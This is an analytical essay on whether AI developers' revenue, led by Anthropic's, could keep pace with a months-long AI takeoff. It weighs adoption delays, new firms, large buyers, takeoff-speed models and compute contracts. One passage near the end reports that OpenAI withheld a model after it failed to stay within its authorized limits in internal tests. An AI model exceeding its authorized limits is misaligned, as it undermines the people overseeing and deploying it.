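In 2026 AI agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another, converting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. A careful programmer reading 400 lines an hour would need about eight months of full-time work just to read that much code once. Rewriting old software is a large part of many integration projects, so work at this speed could remove one of the main reasons they take so long.

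The new version of Bun was unusually easy to check because it was supposed to do what the old one already did, so programmers could run both and compare the results. Bun also had a large collection of automatic tests, so an agent that broke something could find out within minutes and try again without waiting for a person. Nobody had to agree on what the program should do, and users didn't have to change how they worked. Getting permission wasn't an obstacle either, since Anthropic had bought the company behind Bun in December 2025.

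An insurer's claims process has no such tests. Its written rules may require two managers to sign large claims, while everyone in the office knows that one signs without reading and the other catches most of the fraud. An agent working only from the written rules could remove the second manager's check and keep the first's. What the staff know about the managers is tacit knowledge, which people use at work but haven't written down and may find hard to explain.

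Patel gives an example from a dinner with a biologist, whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a type of immune cell or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains hundreds of small tasks like this one, which change from day to day. A person just learns them, but training a separate model for each would cost more than it saved.

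More capable AI could learn some of this by watching people work and asking them questions, though staff may not want to answer honestly if they expect the AI to replace them. It could also compare thousands of past claims with the written rules to find where practice differs, which no consultant would have time to do. Someone at the insurer would still have to say which differences were deliberate.

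Even partial help from AI could shorten installation considerably. Suppose that of the nine months the insurer needs to install its claims agent, four go on software and data, and five on reviews, decisions and training staff. If AI did the software and data work ten times as fast, installation would take 5.4 months. If it also halved the other five months, for example by drafting security documents and training materials, installation would take 2.9 months. The insurer could then start using the agent about halfway through a six-month takeoff instead of three months after it ended.

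### New firms built around AI

A new firm built around AI has no old process to replace and no staff who fear for their jobs. If such firms took customers from established ones, AI developers could earn more without waiting for the established firms to reorganize.

New firms take years to displace incumbents, even when they grow very fast. Suppose new firms begin with 0.5% of a market and triple their sales every year while the market stays the same size. They would have 0.9% after six months, 1.5% after one year, 4.5% after two and 13.5% after three. Even if their sales grew tenfold a year, they would have 1.6% after six months and 5% after a year.

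New firms would increase AI spending more than their market share suggests, because they use AI more heavily. Suppose they spend fifty times as much on AI per dollar of sales as established firms. That is roughly the gap in spending per employee between the top 10% of Ramp's paying customers and the median. If established firms' habits didn't change and the new firms tripled in size each year, total AI spending would grow about sixfold over three years, an average of 1.8-fold a year. In the first six months it would grow by only 14%.

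Tripling for three years looks optimistic for a whole group of firms, given data on American businesses. New firms make up roughly 8% of employers each year but employ only about 2% of private-sector workers, and around half close within five years. Firms up to five years old employ about a tenth of the workforce.

These figures come from an economy in which growing firms had to find and train people. A firm run mostly by AI could expand as fast as it could pay for computing, so its growth would depend more on how quickly customers came to trust it. However capable its AI, a new firm would lack a track record. A hospital hiring a billing company asks for references from other hospitals and several years of accounts, and someone buying life insurance wants to know that the insurer will still exist in thirty years.

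Some new firms could make up for a missing track record by working under an established company's name, promising to pay for any mistakes, or selling themselves to a large competitor. A track record matters less in markets where customers can try a product for free and leave at any time, such as those for many kinds of software, and new firms could spread much faster there. Anthropic is a young company, and its sales have grown about tenfold a year.

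### A few very large buyers

Developers may not need most firms to adopt AI, at least for a while. Anthropic's five largest customers paid it about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an annualized average of $2.2 billion each. A single executive can also speed up spending considerably. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose sharply after the chief technology officer set a goal for output.

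AI that learned on the job might favor large organizations further. Patel explains that chips run a model efficiently only when they process thousands of requests at once. A big company's employees and agents could send enough requests to run its own version of a model efficiently. An individual with a personal version might need more than a hundred times as much computing for the same work.

A lab that sells to only a handful of buyers is limited by how much each can spend. Tripling Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion through ten customers would require each to spend another $16 billion a year. A company with 200,000 employees who cost $100,000 each has a payroll of $20 billion, so to justify spending $16 billion on AI, it would have to replace most of its staff or find a great deal of new work for AI. Only governments and a few of the largest companies could easily afford that much,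 and several of those companies, including Google and Meta, develop their own models.

Internal politics is harder in such organizations than in small ones. A chief executive can approve $16 billion but doesn't know which of 200,000 people's tasks AI could take over. The managers who do know would often lose staff and budget if they told the chief executive. Better AI could show where the savings were, but the affected managers could still dispute its findings, and their cooperation would matter while both systems were running. In a government, unions and legislators would also have a say.

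During a takeoff, the largest user of AI labor might be the developer itself. It could put millions of AI researchers to work without a contract or a legal review, but it would earn no revenue from them.

### Telling slow adoption from missing capability

Adoption can be slow because the product doesn't work. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because of legal rules, but also because many AI tools were too narrow to replace them. Anyone who blamed only the rules would overestimate how much changing them would help. Blaming only the product can also be a mistake, since specialists still do much of the screening for diabetic eye disease years after the FDA authorized software that can do it without them.

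Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing how fast firms adopt a tool that already works with how fast they adopt one that doesn't. Suppose a developer sells accounting departments one agent that matches invoices to orders and another that negotiates with suppliers. The agents cost about the same and go through the same reviews. Independent testers try both on the firms' past cases and find that only the invoice agent is reliable enough to save money.

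| | Use after one year | Shortfall from full use |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent (works) | 40% of firms | 60 points |
| Negotiating agent (doesn't work yet) | 5% of firms | 95 points |

If the negotiating agent had worked, perhaps 40% of firms would have used it too. If so, missing capability accounts for 35 points of its shortfall from full adoption, and slow adoption accounts for the other 60. If almost all firms had adopted the invoice agent within the year, Patel would be right that capability was the main obstacle. If hardly any had used either agent, the result would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

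The testers must judge whether a tool works without looking at its sales, or they would repeat the circular step in Patel's argument from revenue. The two tasks should also be about equally sensitive, since a firm may be slower to let AI negotiate than to let it match invoices, even if the AI does both well. Researchers could avoid comparing tasks of different sensitivity by following a single tool as new models make it reliable. If capability had been the obstacle, use should rise within weeks of the improvement at all kinds of firms.

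The evidence is mixed. Use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated at both early and late adopters in early 2026, which suggests that limited capability had been holding them back. But large companies were slow to adopt Claude Code, which suggests that approval and persuasion take time even when a tool works. Neither case involves work that requires a firm to reorganize much, so both probably understate the delay for work that does.

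Another test would track how much customers use a model when they stay on the same one. In a thread that Zvi quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel rejects the idea that existing AI would transform the economy even if all progress stopped. He says large companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of the models, rather than because managers are too conservative. If so, use of a given model should level off soon after customers get it. Developers could check this in their records, although customers who stay on an old model are probably the ones it suits best. If those customers kept giving the model more work for a year or two, adoption would be lagging behind capability, and revenue could keep rising long after a takeoff had ended.

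## How far revenue could grow in a takeoff lasting months

How much customers could add to developers' revenue during a takeoff depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

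### How long a takeoff might last

These estimates assume that AI can already do all the work of AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden simulated many takeoffs, drawing values for three uncertain quantities from wide ranges. Software efficiency means how much capability a developer gets from a given set of chips.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2- to 32-fold |
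| r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Further gains in efficiency before software reaches its limits | 10^6- to 10^16-fold |

The value of r largely determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 11% less time if r is 1.2 and 19% more if r is 0.8.

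If software efficiency now triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, and an eightfold speed-up would cut the next doubling to about one month. Ten doublings would be a thousandfold gain, equal to roughly three years of progress at the recent pace, counting both more chips and better software. They would take about six months if r is 1.2 and about two years if r is 0.8, so a small difference in r could give customers four times as long to adapt.

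Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past research that AI feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But nobody has observed fully automated AI research. The limits of software are even more speculative. Davidson based his range for them on interviews with people who guessed how far efficiency could rise, and he later accepted in an online discussion that the uncertainty is much wider. A wider range would make very large takeoffs more likely.

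*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. The researchers measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that efficiency doubles whenever effort does. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

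The actual gain seems to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. By the end of that period, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, up from a benefit close to zero at the start. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the current gain per point.

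The 15% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

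A takeoff could also begin and then stop. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" when AI improves some parts of model training but not others.

### Revenue after six and twelve months

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The table shows how far this figure would rise if the company repeated its third-quarter growth of 47%, returned to tenfold growth a year, or repeated its second-quarter growth of 144%.

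| Growth rate | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter | $147 billion | $318 billion |
| Tenfold a year | $215 billion | $680 billion |
| 144% a quarter | $405 billion | $2.4 trillion |

Each amount is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic would earn much less during the first six months, at $62 billion, $84 billion and $143 billion, respectively. Starting from October's run rate of $81 billion would raise all the figures by about a fifth.

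Revenue could lag far behind capability even on the fastest of these paths. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI recently grew about fivefold a year. If a takeoff compressed three years of progress into one, and revenue still grew fivefold for each year's worth of progress, revenue would grow 125-fold in that year. Anthropic's annual revenue alone would then be $8.5 trillion, more than half of what American employers pay their employees each year.

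### How much work firms would have to hand over

American employee compensation was about $15.7 trillion in 2025. The share of that work firms would have to hand over to AI to reach a given AI revenue depends on the price of AI. The insurer in the earlier examples paid $1 million a year for an agent that took over $4 million of work. The table assumes the same ratio, so AI costs a quarter as much as the people who would otherwise do the work.

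| Path | Revenue as a share of compensation | Share of work handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 47% a quarter, after six months | 0.9% | 4% |
| 47% a quarter, after twelve months | 2.0% | 8% |
| Tenfold a year, after six months | 1.4% | 5% |
| Tenfold a year, after twelve months | 4.3% | 17% |
| 144% a quarter, after six months | 2.6% | 10% |
| 144% a quarter, after twelve months | 15% | 61% |

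These shares are calculated as if all of Anthropic's customers were American and all of their spending replaced paid work. Excluding sales abroad and spending on work that would otherwise go undone would lower the shares, while including other developers' sales would raise them. If other developers together earned as much as Anthropic and half of all sales were abroad, those two corrections would cancel.

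Growth of 47% a quarter requires no change in customers' behavior for the first six months. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, equivalent to 48% a quarter, and most of its recent growth came from existing customers. The second six months would be harder. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers, who would cost $340 billion a year at $200,000 each. Revenue of $318 billion is nearly that much, so much of it would have to come from foreign customers, additional software or other kinds of work. Outside software, most firms are still at an early stage of adopting AI agents. In McKinsey's survey, no more than 12% of organizations were scaling agents in any one business function.

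Anthropic's revenue run rate grew at a rate of more than tenfold a year between January and October 2026, but it started from $9 billion. Growing tenfold in a year from $68 billion would mean adding $612 billion. Reaching $680 billion from American private employers alone would require firms with about 70% of private-sector employees to spend as much per employee with Anthropic as the top 10% of Ramp's paying customers typically spent on AI in June. Six months of growth at this pace would require the same spending per employee from firms with about 22% of employees.

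A takeoff could make tenfold growth more likely by pushing AI past the reliability threshold in many kinds of work at once, or by letting AI do more of the integration. But firms would still have to let it act, which few of the large companies in PYMNTS's November survey were willing to do.

Anthropic has kept up **growth of roughly 144% a quarter** for two quarters, adding about $38 billion to its annualized revenue. To continue at that pace, it would now have to add $337 billion in the same amount of time. That might be possible if a few very large customers bought heavily and software firms expanded their use again.

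Sustaining this pace for a full year looks nearly impossible. Jobs that people can do entirely from home account for a little under half of American wages, so AI that works only on computers could hardly do 61% of all work. If AI cost as much as people did, firms would have to give it only 15% of work, but switching would save them no money. Most of the $2.4 trillion would have to come from work that nobody does today.

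### Whether a developer could pay for a takeoff without customers

Premise 5 of the argument is that a takeoff cannot continue without AI labor revenue. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of this. Nolan reports that the company had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter and ended the quarter with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If all revenue stopped, this money would last about two years at the same level of expenses, or just over one year if expenses doubled. Banks might withdraw the credit line from a company without revenue, but credit is only part of the total.

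Anthropic's contracts don't change this result much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations is due in the twelve months after September 30. Anthropic could pay that with no revenue from customers and still have about $76 billion left for salaries and other costs.

The developer could also sell more shares. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in November, so new shares worth 2% of the company would raise about $40 billion, more than two quarters of its operating expenses. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets already depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A takeoff might raise those expectations even if sales were flat. But if investors thought customers' adoption would never catch up, the share price could fall just when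 the developer needed money.

Extra revenue would also buy few chips that could arrive during the takeoff. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic attributes its recent rise in revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that $321.4 billion of leases signed by June 30 had not yet started. If Anthropic earned an extra $50 billion during a takeoff in the first half of 2027 and spent it on chips, most would probably arrive in 2028.

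Developers can get some computing sooner by paying more, as Anthropic did with short-term rentals in the third quarter. Revenue could therefore help one developer outbid another for existing chips, but renting does not increase the total number of chips in the world.

A lack of customers would free some chips for research, but not many. At most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, while at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Moving all the serving capacity to research would increase research computing by at most 40%. It would also cost Anthropic nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar's worth of chips it moved.

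Premise 5 therefore looks false for a six-month takeoff at a developer as well funded as Anthropic. A developer with little cash and no willing investors could still run out of money.

### When revenue would matter

If a takeoff lasted several years, chips bought with this year's revenue could arrive in time to speed it up. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model as an economic loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing, and computing makes AI better. On their scale, acceleration sustains itself only if the loops add up to more than 1. At 9% per point, the software loop reaches about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. If customers adopted AI slowly, improvements in AI would raise revenue less, and the total might stay below 1.

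Developers also have to keep up their payments over those years. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to come due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, well above its third-quarter pace of $68 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

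Some of Anthropic's lenders have protected themselves against weak revenue. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and Blackstone finance Broadcom chips and networking equipment, and a new company leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

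Anthropic can also issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, receiving about $118 of shares for every $100 it was owed. Anthropic could afford the extra interest, but missing the conditions might discourage lenders from financing its next data centers.

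Suppose two developers have equally good models and each uses $20 billion of computing a year for research. One earns $20 billion more from customers and spends it on renting chips for research. It then has twice as much research computing as its competitor, even if the world's stock of chips hasn't changed. The competitor could also use investors' money, but might have to raise it on worse terms.

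Amodei and Patel disagree about how valuable such an advantage would be. Amodei said that once a developer spends tens of billions of dollars a year on research computing, each additional dollar brings a smaller improvement. Patel replied that more computing still matters if a competitor is buying it. Patel's point would be stronger in a takeoff that sustains itself, because a small lead could grow quickly. If progress soon ran into diminishing returns, the developer with less income would have time to catch up.

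### Buying computing one to two years ahead

Slow adoption may affect a takeoff most before the takeoff begins, because developers must order computing one to two years ahead. In a hypothetical example that Amodei gave Patel, Anthropic expects its revenue to grow tenfold a year and reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. It therefore orders $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

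If Anthropic had $800 billion of revenue and a $1 trillion bill, it would lose $200 billion in the first year, before paying its staff. That is more than all the cash, investments and credit it had in September 2026, so the bankruptcy that Amodei warned of would be likely. If growth came a year late, Anthropic would have $100 billion of revenue to pay the same bill.

The $800 billion example is extreme because the developer spends all its expected revenue on computing. In Amodei's other example, a developer spends $100 billion on computing and earns $150 billion. At that ratio, a developer that expected $1 trillion in revenue would order $667 billion of computing and could survive on $800 billion in revenue. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, and the developer would lose $417 billion a year.

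Suppose the developer doesn't know whether customers will want to buy $1 trillion or $250 billion of AI. The table shows the developer's annual profit in billions of dollars.

| Computing ordered | Demand of $1 trillion | Demand of $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $667 billion | +333 | −417 |
| $167 billion | +83 | +83 |

The large order is more profitable on average only if the chance of high demand is above two-thirds. A cautious developer would want better odds, since losing $417 billion could destroy it. But the developer can still use unsold computing to train models. If each dollar of that computing were worth 50 cents to its research, the threshold would fall to one-half.

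Suppose the developer thinks the chance is 50% and places the small order. Two years later, customers want $1 trillion of AI, but the developer can serve only $250 billion. Revenue is low even though customers adopted quickly, because the developer had expected that they might not. A takeoff that began then would also run on a quarter of the chips the large order would have provided.

Amodei accepts this risk. He told Patel that Anthropic bought enough computing for strong growth, but not for a tenfold increase every year. He was much more confident about when AI would become highly capable than about when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. Better evidence on adoption could therefore increase investment now, even if customers adopted no faster.

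Anthropic has since signed much larger contracts, but a lot of the capacity won't be available for years. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has reserved $125 to $150 billion of capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031. These contracts would help a takeoff in 2029 far more than one in 2027.

### When revenue lags for other reasons

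A shortage of chips could limit revenue growth. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, according to Tom's Hardware. If it had used all its computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, at the same prices and efficiency, its revenue would have been at least 3.8 times as high. Growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue 35-fold in a year. To grow that much on a fixed stock of chips, Anthropic might need up to nine times as much revenue from each chip serving customers, even if it stopped all research.

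Revenue could grow substantially during a takeoff lasting months. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Better software could raise that figure further by letting each chip serve more customers. But competition might lower prices, so revenue could rise much less than the amount of work AI does.

A developer might stop selling its best model because the model is more useful for its own research, or because it wants to keep the model from competitors. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic can't completely prevent other AI companies from using its models internally. In a takeoff, selling the best model could give those companies a better AI researcher. The developer could sell an older model instead, but customers would pay less for it.

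Developers can also lose revenue by withholding models for safety reasons. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Any revenue OpenAI lost as a result would not be due to slow customer adoption. Epoch AI has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption may have been short. But in a six-month takeoff, a two-month delay would take up a third of the time available for sales.

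Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could improve quickly at algorithms, mathematics and some programming while making little progress at running a clinic or negotiating a contract. Revenue from clinics would stay low even if they were ready to adopt AI, because it couldn't do the work.

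Outsiders could partly tell these explanations apart.

| Reason for low revenue | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Idle chips, and better models on sale that few firms use |
| Too few chips | Usage limits, waiting lists or rising prices |
| Models kept for research or withheld for safety | Unreleased models that do much better in tests than those on sale |
| Narrow progress | Large gains in mathematics and AI research, but small gains in ordinary jobs |

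Several of these factors could limit revenue at once. A developer might withhold its best model and run short of chips for the models it does sell, while its hospital customers take a year to approve those models. To measure how much each factor mattered, outsiders would need test results for unreleased models and figures for unused computing capacity. Developers would have commercial reasons to keep both secret during a takeoff.
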